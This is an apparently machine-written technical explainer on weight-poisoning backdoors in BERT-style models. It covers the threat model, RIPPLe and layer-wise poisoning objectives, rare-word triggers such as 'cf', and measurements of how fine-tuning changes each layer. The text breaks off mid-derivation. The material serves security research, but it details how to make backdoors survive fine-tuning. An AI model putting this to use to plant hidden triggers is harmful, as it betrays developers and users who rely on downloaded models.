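# Backdoors planted in the lower layers of BERT-style models to survive fine-tuning

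## What is weight poisoning, and why can fine-tuning erase it?

Weight poisoning is an attack on people who build on pretrained language models. The attacker plants a backdoor in a pretrained model by altering its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes), then publishes the model as an ordinary download. When a particular word or pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input, the model gives the output the attacker chose. On all other text it behaves normally. People who download a pretrained model usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on data for their own task. This data contains no triggers, and the extra training can erase the backdoor even when nobody suspects it is there.

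An attacker therefore needs a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) proposed planting it in the layers nearest the input, arguing that fine-tuning changes those layers least. They were responding to a weakness in earlier attacks on BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018.

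### BERT and the practice of downloading it

BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 30,000 and looks up a starting vector, called the embedding, for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of all the other tokens, so by the last layer each vector reflects its token's context. The base version in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 12 layers, 768 numbers in each vector, and 110 million weights in total. The layers near the input are called the lower layers, and those near the output are called the upper layers.

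BERT places a token, [CLS], which stands for no word, in front of every text. Each layer produces a vector for this token, but classification normally uses only the last layer's vector, as a summary of the whole text. A small added layer, the classification head, turns that vector into a score for each label. For a task with two labels, the head in Devlin and colleagues' design has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in the layers below it.

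Fine-tuning adjusts the head and all the pretrained weights together. SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, has about 67,000 training examples, so three passes in batches of 32 make roughly 6,300 small updates. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and Devlin and colleagues recommend trying 0.00005, 0.00003 and 0.00002.

People download pretrained models because pretraining takes far more computing than fine-tuning. Pretraining BERT's base model took four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, while any of the fine-tuning runs in the BERT paper takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU. The main site for sharing such models is Hugging Face, which had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the site's download history,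 filtering out downloads probably made by automated software. The standard English version of BERT ranked second of all time, with 2.9% of downloads. Text encoders, the family that includes BERT, made up 76.8% of downloads before late 2022, but larger generative models have since taken over much of that traffic.

### What the attacker controls and knows

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) sets out the threat model. The attacker controls the weights until they are released, and could distribute them by pretending to host a mirror of a standard model or by offering a model supposedly specialised for some field. The user then decides everything about training, including the optimiser and the learning rate, and the attacker knows none of these choices. Later the attacker sends the finished classifier a text containing the trigger, such as a spam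 message meant to pass a filter.

Kurita and colleagues consider two levels of attacker knowledge about the user's data. In the stronger case, the attacker has the dataset that the user will fine-tune on, which is plausible when it is a public benchmark. In the weaker case, the attacker has only proxy data, a public dataset for a similar task, such as IMDb's long film reviews in place of SST-2's single sentences. A survey by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, classes the proxy-data case as a grey-box attack because the attacker knows the model's architecture and the task but lacks the user's data and training method. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) still uses the same basic set-up, starting from a model with poisoned pretrained weights and studying whether clean fine-tuning can overwrite the poisoning.

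In symbols, write $\theta$ for the weights and $\mathrm{FT}(\theta)$ for the weights after the user's fine-tuning. The poisoning loss $\mathcal{L}_P$ is low when the model gives triggered texts the target label, the label that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)),$$

on the condition that the fine-tuned model does about as well on clean text as one from honest weights, since a poor result would make the user suspicious. The difficulty lies in the inner term. The loss that matters is the one after a training run that the attacker neither controls nor sees. The simple way out is to ignore fine-tuning and minimise $\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)$ directly on a mix of clean and triggered texts. This is the BadNet baseline, after an earlier attack on image classifiers.

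Kurita and colleagues used five rare strings as triggers: "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". A common word would activate the backdoor in ordinary texts, and training on clean data would soon overwrite its effect. In one of their examples, the model gave a scathing sentence about a film a 0.10% probability of being positive. Inserting "cf" raised the probability to 100%.

The usual measure of success is the label flip rate (LFR). Take the test texts whose true label is *not* the target label, insert the trigger into each, and count how many the model now assigns to the target label:

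$$\mathrm{LFR} = \frac{\text{triggered texts from other classes that get the target label}}{\text{all triggered texts from other classes}}.$$

Suppose the target label is "positive" and the test set has 200 negative reviews. If the model labels 130 of them positive once "cf" is added, the LFR is 130/200 = 65%. Positive reviews are excluded because they already have the target label. An unpoisoned model also mislabels some negative reviews, so its LFR is usually above zero. In Kurita and colleagues' SST-2 experiments it was 4.2%, which is the baseline for the other figures. Clean accuracy is measured separately, on ordinary texts without the trigger. Many later papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output.

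### Why clean training weakens a trigger it never sees

Fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor even though the user's data contain almost no instances of the trigger "cf". The embedding of "cf" barely changes, but the trigger's influence on the label also depends on the weights of the 12 layers, which process every text, and fine-tuning changes those weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the network had learned for an earlier one.

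Kurita and colleagues made this precise for a single step. At the released weights $\theta_P$, let $p$ be the gradient of the poisoning loss and $g$ the gradient of the user's loss $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$. One step of plain gradient descent on the user's loss, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the weights from $\theta_P$ to $\theta_P - \eta g$. The poisoning loss then changes by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_P = -\eta\, p^{\top} g + O(\eta^2).$$

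To first order, then, the change is minus the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, the poisoning gradient is (2, 1), and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Fine-tuning gradient | Inner product with (2, 1) | Change in poisoning loss | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −1 | +0.1 | weaker |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.3 | stronger |

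In the first row, the step changes the weights by (+0.1, −0.1). The increase in the first weight adds 0.2 to the poisoning loss and the decrease in the second subtracts 0.1, for a net increase of 0.1. Training on the two tasks moves the weights in conflicting directions, and the step follows the user's task because only the user is still training.

RIPPLe, the method that Kurita and colleagues built on this argument, adds a penalty for such conflict while the attacker is still preparing the weights. The attacker minimises

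$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; -\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty (0.1 in most of their experiments). With the vectors above, only the first row incurs a penalty, of $\lambda \times 1$. The other two rows cost nothing, since the penalty asks only that fine-tuning do no harm. An attacker with proxy data computes the fine-tuning gradient on those data and hopes that it points roughly the same way.

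The argument covers only one step, taken from the released weights, while fine-tuning on SST-2 takes thousands of steps, nearly all of them from weights the attacker never had. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but BERT users normally train with Adam, which rescales each weight's update and so can change the direction of the step.

The $O(\eta^2)$ remainder is a further problem. If the attacker has trained the backdoor thoroughly, the poisoning loss is near a minimum and its gradient is close to zero, so the first-order term is small whatever the angle between the gradients. What remains is mostly the curvature term $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^{\top} H g$, where $g$ is the fine-tuning gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the poisoning loss. Near a minimum this term cannot be negative, so it can only hurt the backdoor. RIPPLe's penalty does not reduce it. The term grows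 with the square of the learning rate, so raising the rate from 2e-5 to 5e-5 multiplies it by 6.25.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models and measured the cosine similarity between the poisoning gradient and the clean gradient, which is their inner product after scaling both vectors to length one. For a plain BadNet backdoor the similarity was 0.20, and clean fine-tuning on SST-2 cut the ASR from 100% to 70%. With a trigger chosen to raise the similarity to 0.60, the ASR stayed at 100%. On the first-order argument, even a similarity of 0.20 should have helped the backdoor, because it is positive, although the paper describes it as a conflict between the tasks. The paper took the gradients only at the final layer's token vectors, which may hide conflict elsewhere in the network. With just two triggers to compare,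 the result supports the idea that better alignment helps, but gives no reason to think that avoiding a negative inner product is enough.

### What the attacks of 2020 achieved

Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned BERT models on SST-2 for three epochs with a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 32, then repeated the test with a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 8. Their strongest variant, RIPPLES, replaces the trigger words' embeddings before applying RIPPLe.

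| Attacker's data | Method | LFR at 2e-5, batch 32 (%) | LFR at 5e-5, batch 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| SST-2 itself | BadNet | 100 | 39.5 |
| SST-2 itself | RIPPLe | 100 | 50.5 |
| SST-2 itself | RIPPLES | 100 | 63.1 |
| IMDb as proxy | BadNet | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| IMDb as proxy | RIPPLe | 99.8 | 29.6 |
| IMDb as proxy | RIPPLES | 100 | 52.8 |

At the lower learning rate, the penalty helped most with IMDb reviews as proxy data, where it raised the LFR from 14.5% to 99.8%. With Yelp or Amazon reviews, BadNet also reached 100%, and RIPPLe's advantage was about a point of clean accuracy. In the harsher setting, RIPPLe had a lower LFR than BadNet with both Yelp (14.3% against 25.5%) and Amazon (10.3% against 14.7%).

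To find out which fine-tuning setting lowered the LFR, Kurita and colleagues changed one at a time for RIPPLES, with SST-2 as the attacker's data. The LFR stayed at 100% when they added weight decay or replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, and was 99.7% with a batch size of 8. Raising the learning rate from 2e-5 to 5e-5 cut it to 65.0%. Poisoning the model at 5e-5 instead of 2e-5, to match the higher fine-tuning rate, did not help. The LFR after the harsher fine-tuning was then 60.2%, slightly below the 63.1% in the table.

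The weakness is serious for an attacker because 5e-5 is an ordinary learning rate, one of the three that Devlin and colleagues recommend. But it protects users less than it seems to. Raising only the learning rate also lowered the poisoned model's clean accuracy, from 92.3% to 90.1%, so a user who tries several rates and keeps the most accurate model would tend to pick the one at which the backdoor survives. Users have another reason to choose low rates, which help preserve the backdoor. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) found that BERT needs a low rate such as 2e-5 to keep its pretrained knowledge, and that training fails to converge at 4e-4.

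Other tasks gave different results. On OffensEval, a dataset for detecting offensive posts, RIPPLES kept an LFR of 100% even in the harsher setting when the attacker had the user's data, and 81.7% or 91.3% with proxy data. This may be partly because each text carried three trigger words, compared with one in SST-2. On the Enron spam emails, RIPPLES reached only 57.8% even at the lower learning rate and with full knowledge of the data. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signs of spam are too strong for a trigger to override. The drop to 65% therefore applies to one task and one pretrained model, and the learning rate at which a backdoor fails will vary.

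A low LFR after fine-tuning also doesn't prove that the backdoor has been fully erased. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested models that three purpose-built defences had apparently cleaned. A few epochs of training on data with a small number of poisoned samples brought the ASR back above 80% in most cases, but had little effect on models that had never had a backdoor, so some trace of the backdoor had remained in the cleaned models' weights. In the threat model here, however, the attacker cannot retrain the user's model, so the attack still fails if the trigger no longer flips labels.

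BadNet and RIPPLe both compute the poisoning loss from the last layer's [CLS] vector, which the user's fine-tuning loss also uses. RIPPLe tries to reduce the conflict between the two losses but does not account for where in the network the backdoor sits. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018) had already given some reason to think that location might matter. It advised users to start fine-tuning at the last layer and work downwards, because the last layer holds the least general knowledge and training all layers at once risks forgetting. If fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers, an attacker might be able to preserve the backdoor by planting it in the lower layers instead of reducing the conflict between the losses.

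## How much does fine-tuning change each layer of BERT?

On most tasks that researchers have measured, fine-tuning changes BERT's upper layers more than its lower ones, which agrees with what Li, Song and colleagues observed. But "change" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them doesn't settle the others:

- *Change in weights* is how far the numbers inside a layer move from their pretrained values.
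- *Change in representations* is how much the vectors coming out of a layer differ, for the same text, before and after fine-tuning.
- *Change in contribution* is how much the finished classifier's accuracy depends on what fine-tuning did to that layer.

Fine-tuning could change BERT's representations most near the output even if it changed every layer's weights by the same amount, because changes accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose a network has two layers that each multiply their input by a weight of 1, and fine-tuning raises both weights to 1.1. For an input of 1, the first layer's output rises from 1 to 1.1 and the second's from 1 to 1.21. A layer's weights can also change a lot without affecting performance on the task, so the size of the change doesn't show how much it contributes to that performance.

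The attack relies on the lower layers computing nearly the same thing for a triggered text after fine-tuning as before. Write $h_\ell(t;\theta)$ for the [CLS] vector at layer $\ell$ when the model reads a triggered text $t$, and $\Delta_k$ for the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights of layer $k$, counting the embeddings as layer 0. To first order,

$$h_\ell(t;\theta_P+\Delta) - h_\ell(t;\theta_P) \approx \sum_{k \le \ell} \frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial \theta_k}\,\Delta_k .$$

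The sum includes only weight changes at or below layer $\ell$, so if fine-tuning changes the lower layers only slightly, the trigger's signal would normally stay intact there. The sum doesn't include how much a layer contributes to the user's task. The backdoor also works only if the upper layers and the classification head keep turning that signal into the target label, which stable lower layers can't guarantee. The BERT measurements below all use ordinary text and unpoisoned weights, so they are only indirect evidence of how little the lower layers of a backdoored model change.

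### Weights

The most direct measurement comes from Grießhaber, Maucher and Vu (2020), in *Fine-tuning BERT for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding via Active Learning*. They trained BERT-base for three epochs on fewer than 1,000 labelled examples from QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. They then averaged the absolute change across the 7,087,872 weights in each layer. When they picked the examples at random, layers nearer the output generally changed more.

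When Grießhaber and colleagues used active learning, which picks the examples on which the model's predictions are most uncertain, the upper layers changed less. They concluded that such examples mainly train the lower layers. If that's right, the pattern of change across layers depends on the user's choice of data, even within a single task. The evidence is thin, though, because they plotted the changes for only one dataset and replaced BERT's usual classification head with a larger convolutional network, which may alter what the layers below it have to learn.

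### Attention maps and vectors

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) compared BERT-base's attention maps before and after fine-tuning. These maps are tables of numbers that determine how strongly each token draws on every other token. Each layer has 12 attention heads, each producing its own map. They fine-tuned the model on seven tasks for three epochs with a batch size of 32, then measured the cosine similarity between each head's original and fine-tuned maps, averaged over up to 1,000 texts per task. On six of the seven tasks, including SST-2, the attention maps changed most in the last two layers.

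The exception was QQP, a set of question pairs from the site Quora that asks whether two questions are duplicates. Kovaleva and colleagues don't explain it. Dataset size alone can't be the reason, because QQP has about 400,000 examples and MNLI, which follows the usual pattern, has about 440,000. (MNLI asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.)

Attention maps also show only part of a layer. A map depends directly on the layer's query and key matrices, which hold about a sixth of the layer's weights. Two thirds of the weights are in the feed-forward part, where a change would show up only in the maps of later layers.

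Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, looked at the vectors themselves. They took 5,000 tokens, computed the similarity of every pair of token vectors at a given layer, did the same in the fine-tuned model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means that the arrangement of the vectors has survived intact. They tested three tasks on sentences from Wikipedia:

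- For MNLI, the score was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer.
- For SQuAD, which asks the model to find the answer to a question in a passage, the vectors stayed close to the originals through layer 7 and then diverged steeply.
- For dependency parsing, which works out the grammatical links between words, they diverged from layer 4 or 5.

Fine-tuning generally changes the lower half of BERT little, but parsing is the clearest exception. A backdoor confined to the first three layers might still survive fine-tuning for parsing, but one at layer 5 or 6 would be among vectors that this training changes.

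The test on Wikipedia sentences probably understates how much fine-tuning would affect a backdoor. When Merchant and colleagues repeated the comparison with texts from the fine-tuning task, the vectors changed considerably more, although still mainly in the last few layers. These larger figures are the relevant ones because an attacker's triggered text normally resembles the user's task data, such as a film review with "cf" inserted. The score also ignores rotations. If fine-tuning rotated all the vectors at a layer in the same way, their pairwise similarities would stay the same, but any later component that detected the trigger from a fixed direction would stop working.

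They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover grammatical information from the vectors. For the MNLI and SQuAD models, the probes' scores fell by less than three points on every test. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't erase what pretraining stored. But a probe can recover information that the model no longer uses, so a trigger could still be detectable in the vectors without flipping a label.

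In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) used a task that labels words by part of speech and tracked how fine-tuning moved the centre of each label's cluster of vectors within each layer. Projected onto two dimensions, the movements spanned about 4 units by 6 at layer 2 and about 25 by 20 at layer 12. These are raw distances with a separate projection for each layer, so the ratio between layers is only a rough guide.

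However, even the higher layers kept much of their original layout. In those layers, the distances between clusters before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5 on all four tasks for which Zhou and Srikumar could compute it. They say they can't tell from their analysis why the higher layers change more.

### Resetting and freezing layers

In *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019) measured how much fine-tuning different layers contributes to accuracy. They fine-tuned the 24-layer BERT-large, then reset one third of the layers at a time to their pretrained values, keeping the rest of the model fine-tuned, and measured accuracy again. RTE is a small dataset for the same kind of task as MNLI, and MRPC is a dataset for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases.

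| Task | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) | Lowest 8 layers reset | Middle 8 reset | Top 8 reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.54 | 86.73 | 84.71 | 32.85 |
| RTE | 75.45 | 73.29 | 70.04 | 47.29 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 93.69 | 93.12 | 59.29 |
| MRPC | 90.20 | 87.99 | 80.15 | 78.17 |

Resetting the top third reduced MNLI accuracy to about chance for a three-label task. Resetting the bottom third lowered scores by at most 2.21 points, and on MNLI it slightly raised accuracy. On MRPC, the middle layers mattered almost as much as the top ones.

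The experiment supports the claim that the user's task requires little change to the lower layers, which helps the attacker. It doesn't show that the lower layers' weights stayed nearly the same. They could have moved a long way in directions that the task doesn't need, and such movement could still damage a backdoor. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the top layers, because the classification head learned to use the fine-tuned vectors from the last layer, and resetting the layers just beneath it gives the head inputs unlike those it trained on.

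Freezing layers from the start avoids that mismatch, because the remaining layers and the head can adapt to the frozen ones. In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) froze the embeddings and the first nine layers of BERT-base. Accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 90.8% on SST-2 and from 84.2% to 82.0% on MNLI. Even on QQP, where attention changed in an unusual pattern, the score fell only from 87.9 to 85.3. Freezing the first seven of the 12 layers in RoBERTa, a later encoder with the same architecture and longer pretraining, lowered accuracy on SST-2 by one point.

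The effect of freezing layers again depends on the task. Lee and colleagues found that freezing BERT's first nine layers lowered its score on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, from 58.3 to 47.5. They used a different measure for CoLA (the Matthews correlation), but the relative loss was about 19%, compared with 2% on the sentiment task SST-2. Grammar seems to need changes further down in the model, which fits the parsing result. Sentiment is therefore a fairly easy test for an attack that has to survive fine-tuning.

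### Why learning rate, task and training length matter

A training signal that weakens as it travels down from the output is unlikely to fully explain the pattern with Adam, though this is a common explanation and Merchant and colleagues suggest it as a possible cause. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size, so a weight whose gradient is always 0.1 and one whose gradient is always 0.001 take steps of about the same length, close to the learning rate.

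Layers then differ in how consistent their gradients are. If a lower layer's gradients keep changing sign from batch to batch, its steps cancel out.

The same property lets us estimate roughly how far fine-tuning can move any weight. Over $T$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, a weight moves by about $\eta T$ if every step points the same way, and by about $\eta\sqrt{T}$ if the directions are random. Fine-tuning on SST-2 takes about 6,300 steps in Kurita and colleagues' milder setting (learning rate 2e-5, batch size 32) and about 25,000 in their harsher one (learning rate 5e-5, batch size 8).

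| Setting | Steps all agree | Steps in random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2e-5, batch 32 | 0.13 | 0.0016 |
| 5e-5, batch 8 | 1.25 | 0.0079 |

These figures ignore the usual decay of the learning rate during training, but they suggest that the harsher setting can move weights five to ten times as far, including those in the lower layers. Most of the measurements above compare layers with one another, but a backdoor's survival depends on how far its own layers move in absolute terms. The lower layers could remain the most stable part of the network at every learning rate and still change enough that the trigger stops working.

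The effect of training length is harder to separate from that of the task. Merchant and colleagues trained their parser for 20 epochs, far more than the usual three or so, which may account for some of the change in its lower layers. But an epoch is one pass through the data, and MNLI has over 433,000 sentence pairs, so the parser didn't necessarily get more updates than a model fine-tuned on MNLI. Longer training also doesn't necessarily move the weights much further. When Hao and colleagues fine-tuned on MRPC for 20 epochs beyond the first five, the weights ended up not far from where they had been after five.

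A model's behaviour can also change well before its representations do. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slow drift in representations. In an idealised model it analyses, the features stay fixed and only a linear output layer trains, yet the outputs shift towards the new data from the first update. A short fine-tuning run could therefore stop a backdoor's trigger from working by changing how the top of the network responds to it, while leaving the lower layers almost unchanged.

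### Newer models

The 2025 and 2026 measurements come from decoder models, which generate text one token at a time and are usually much larger than BERT. They are some evidence about how newer encoders might behave, but an encoder with a new classification head may behave differently.

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion weights each. As in earlier work, the weights changed more towards the upper layers, but performance gains correlated most strongly with the change in layers about 60% of the way up.

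In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning changed the attention weights of the 13-billion-weight OLMo2 model by about 0.05 in the early layers and just over 0.10 in the last layer (measured as the overall length of the change). The early layers therefore changed roughly half as much as the last layer, which is still a substantial amount. The model's representations appeared to change less. In the 32-billion-weight version, their similarity to the original stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the end.

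Two papers report exceptions here too. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) found the largest changes in the input embeddings and the output layer. Its measure adds up changes over a whole matrix, so larger matrices score higher, but learning a new language is also an obvious reason for the embeddings to change. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fully fine-tuned four decoder models and found that how attention changes were distributed across layers depended on the model and the task. Which layers changed most was largely unrelated to which layers mattered most for performance.

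In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the important layers before fine-tuning starts. They compared the vectors of neighbouring layers and looked for abrupt shifts. In the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, these shifts occurred between layers 8 and 14 of 32. They traced the shifts mainly to the second and third principal components, which are among the directions in which the vectors vary most.

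After fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues reset five neighbouring layers at a time, much as Hao and colleagues had done with BERT, and recorded the rise in loss. The loss rose most around the layers with abrupt shifts. Across five chat or instruction-tuned models and five datasets, the rank correlation between loss and similarity to neighbouring layers ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. It was much weaker for the base version of Llama 2, which had no chat training, ranging from −0.31 to 0.15. Liu and colleagues describe these "critical" layers as the ones that fine-tuning modifies most, but a rise in loss measures the layers' contribution and is weak evidence of how far their weights moved.

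They then tested whether freezing the critical layers could stop a model from learning a backdoor. The training data paired harmful requests containing a trigger phrase with harmful answers, and other harmful requests with safe answers. They trained each model for one epoch with no layers, the five least-shifting layers, or the five critical layers frozen. The ASR here is the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score.

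| Model | ASR, none frozen (%) | Five least-shifting layers frozen | Five critical layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 35.0 | 17.7 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 22.0 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 74.3 | 51.7 | 42.7 |

Freezing any five layers lowered the attack success rate, but freezing the critical ones lowered it more. On Phi-3 Mini, this advantage was much larger with the trigger "SUDO", where the attack success rate was 46.7% with the least-shifting layers frozen and 16.3% with the critical layers frozen.

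So location affects how easily training can plant a backdoor in a model. The experiment doesn't test whether the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning, because the poisoned examples were part of the fine-tuning data and no clean training followed. When Liu and colleagues trained only the five critical layers on harmless data, the loss fell almost as fast as when they trained the whole model, so the layers that learn a backdoor most easily also seem to be the ones that ordinary training uses most. An attacker who wants layers that clean fine-tuning will barely change may therefore find it harder to plant a backdoor in them.

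## How does layer-wise poisoning plant a trigger in the lower layers?

Layer-wise poisoning (LWP) trains every layer of BERT to respond to the trigger, rather than only the network's final output. During poisoning, Li and colleagues classify each text 12 times, once from the [CLS] vector of each layer, and add up the losses, which gives the lower layers their own training signal.

### What a loss at the last layer leaves open

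The last-layer loss that BadNet and RIPPLe use sends a gradient to all 12 layers, so the lower layers change too. But the loss is low whenever the final vector leads to the target label, regardless of which layer detected the trigger. The token "cf" has a vector at every layer, and attention in any layer can copy information from it into the [CLS] vector, so layer 12 alone could link the trigger to the target label.

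Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Deeply-Supervised Nets* that an image classifier's weights can give a small loss at the output without producing hidden layers that are good for classification. According to *COST-EFF* (2022), when a language model is trained using only the final classifier's loss, its lower layers can't make confident predictions themselves "but rather serve the deep layers".

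In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) traced a backdoor through an image classifier layer by layer. Their poisoned network labelled 98% of images "dog" when a small white square appeared in the corner. They froze its weights and trained six small classifiers attached at different depths. The fourth still gave the correct label for 87% of the triggered images, the fifth for 76% and the sixth for 38%, while the network's final output was correct for only 12%. So the trigger changed most predictions in the later layers, although earlier layers may have encoded the square in a form that the small classifiers didn't use.

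Li and colleagues expect the same of BERT, with the poisoned weights mostly in the upper layers if the loss comes from the top. That is plausible but not certain, because a last-layer loss allows the upper layers to do most of the detection without forcing them to. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) found that the embeddings and the feed-forward modules in the early layers mattered most for the backdoors they studied.

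### The method step by step

For each training text, LWP works as follows:

1. The attacker takes a labelled text from the user's dataset or a proxy and makes a triggered version by inserting the trigger at a random place. The clean text keeps its true label $Y$. The triggered one gets the target label $Y^T$, which was "negative" in the sentiment experiments and "not spam" in the spam ones.
2. BERT processes both versions, and the attacker keeps the [CLS] vector from every layer. Call these $H^i$ for the clean text and $\hat{H}^i$ for the triggered text, where $i$ is the layer.
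3. All 24 vectors go through the same linear classification head, $F_c$.
4. For each vector, the attacker computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the desired label.
5. The attacker adds up the losses and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum.

In its intended form, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{12}\left[\mathcal{L}_P\!\left(F_c(\hat{H}^i),\, Y^T\right) + \mathcal{L}_{FT}\!\left(F_c(H^i),\, Y\right)\right].$$

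The pair of terms for layer 12 is the BadNet objective. LWP adds a pair for each of the other 11 layers, so it poisons all the layers, although it is described as poisoning the first ones. Li and colleagues trained for five epochs with a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 32, then released the weights from the last epoch. They number the layers 0 to 11, so their layer 0 is layer 1 here. Their version for compound triggers adds a term for texts that contain only part of the trigger.

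The published formula, equation 3, swaps the labels, pairing the target label with the clean vector $H^i$ and the true label with the triggered vector $\hat{H}^i$. Equation 4, for compound triggers, has the same error, and both errors appear in the preprint and the EMNLP version. A model trained on equation 3 as written would give ordinary text the target label and give the true label only when the trigger is present. Its clean accuracy on SST-2 would be about 50%, since roughly half the sentences are negative, but Li and colleagues report 89.5%. Their equation 1, which describes poisoning in general, pairs the labels correctly, so the swap is almost certainly a notation error.

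### What the clean text is for

Without the clean-text term, the model could minimise the loss by giving every text the target label. The clean text makes that solution expensive at each layer separately. Suppose half the clean texts already have the target label, and consider what one layer adds to the loss, on average, for a clean text and its triggered version:

| What the head outputs from this layer's vector | Triggered loss | Clean loss | Sum |
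|---|---|---|---|
| Target label with 99% probability for every text | 0.01 | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| 50% for each label, for every text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Target label with 99% if triggered, otherwise 50% for each label | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Target label with 99% if triggered, otherwise the true label with 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The third row matters most for the lower layers, because a layer that can't distinguish good reviews from bad ones can still halve its loss relative to guessing by detecting the trigger.

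The [CLS] token starts from the same vector in every text, so layer 1 is the first place where its vector can depend on the trigger. Attention in that layer takes a weighted average of contributions from the individual tokens, each of which depends only on the token and its position. This average is enough to detect "cf" or "charming", but it's a poor basis for interpreting "far from charming". A single rare trigger word is therefore very easy to detect in layer 1, even though ordinary text is hard to classify there.

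The clean-text term may therefore have a drawback, because it trains the lower layers to sort texts by sentiment as early as possible, although the upper layers need them to preserve other information too. *Improved Techniques for Training Adaptive Deep Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes this conflict in image networks with several classifiers, where features that suit the current classifier may not be the ones later layers need to build better features. *Deep Feature Surgery* (2024) attributes most of the accuracy that such networks lose to conflicting gradients of this kind.

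The term also makes it harder to explain why LWP works. It changes how the lower layers process ordinary text as well as triggered text, and either change might affect how fine-tuning later alters those layers. Li and colleagues didn't test a version with the triggered loss at every layer and the clean loss only at the last, which would have helped separate the effects of the two changes.

### Why all the layers share one head

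With two labels, a linear head is equivalent to a single direction in the space of [CLS] vectors, plus a constant. The further a vector lies along that direction, the higher the probability of the target label. Because LWP uses the same head for all 12 layers, the trigger has to push the [CLS] vector in the same direction at every layer.

In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers, and a head gives the target label when the first number is larger than the second. At layer 1, the trigger adds 2 to the first number. If the later layers pass the vector on unchanged, the same head can detect this signal at every layer up to layer 12. If each layer had its own head, the last layer's head might instead give the target label when the second number is large. Some layer in between would then have to move the signal from the first number to the second. Fine-tuning could break this extra step,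 which would happen above layer 1, where fine-tuning usually changes the weights more.

*Deeply-Supervised Nets* uses the same idea in the proof of a lemma. If a hidden layer classifies well, a later layer can do equally well by copying its input and reusing the same classifier. BERT's architecture makes copying fairly easy because each layer adds its result to its input and then rescales the sum. A signal from layer 1 can stay in the [CLS] vector until a later layer cancels or outweighs it.

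Separate heads might work as well as a shared one in practice, but Li and colleagues didn't compare the two. Sharing also makes the poisoning do more, because the [CLS] vectors of an ordinary BERT differ a good deal between layers and have to be brought into a common form that one head can use.

### How much training signal each layer gets

A layer's weights can affect the [CLS] vectors at that layer and above, but not those below. If $\ell_i$ stands for the pair of loss terms at layer $i$, the gradient for the weights $\theta_k$ of layer $k$ is

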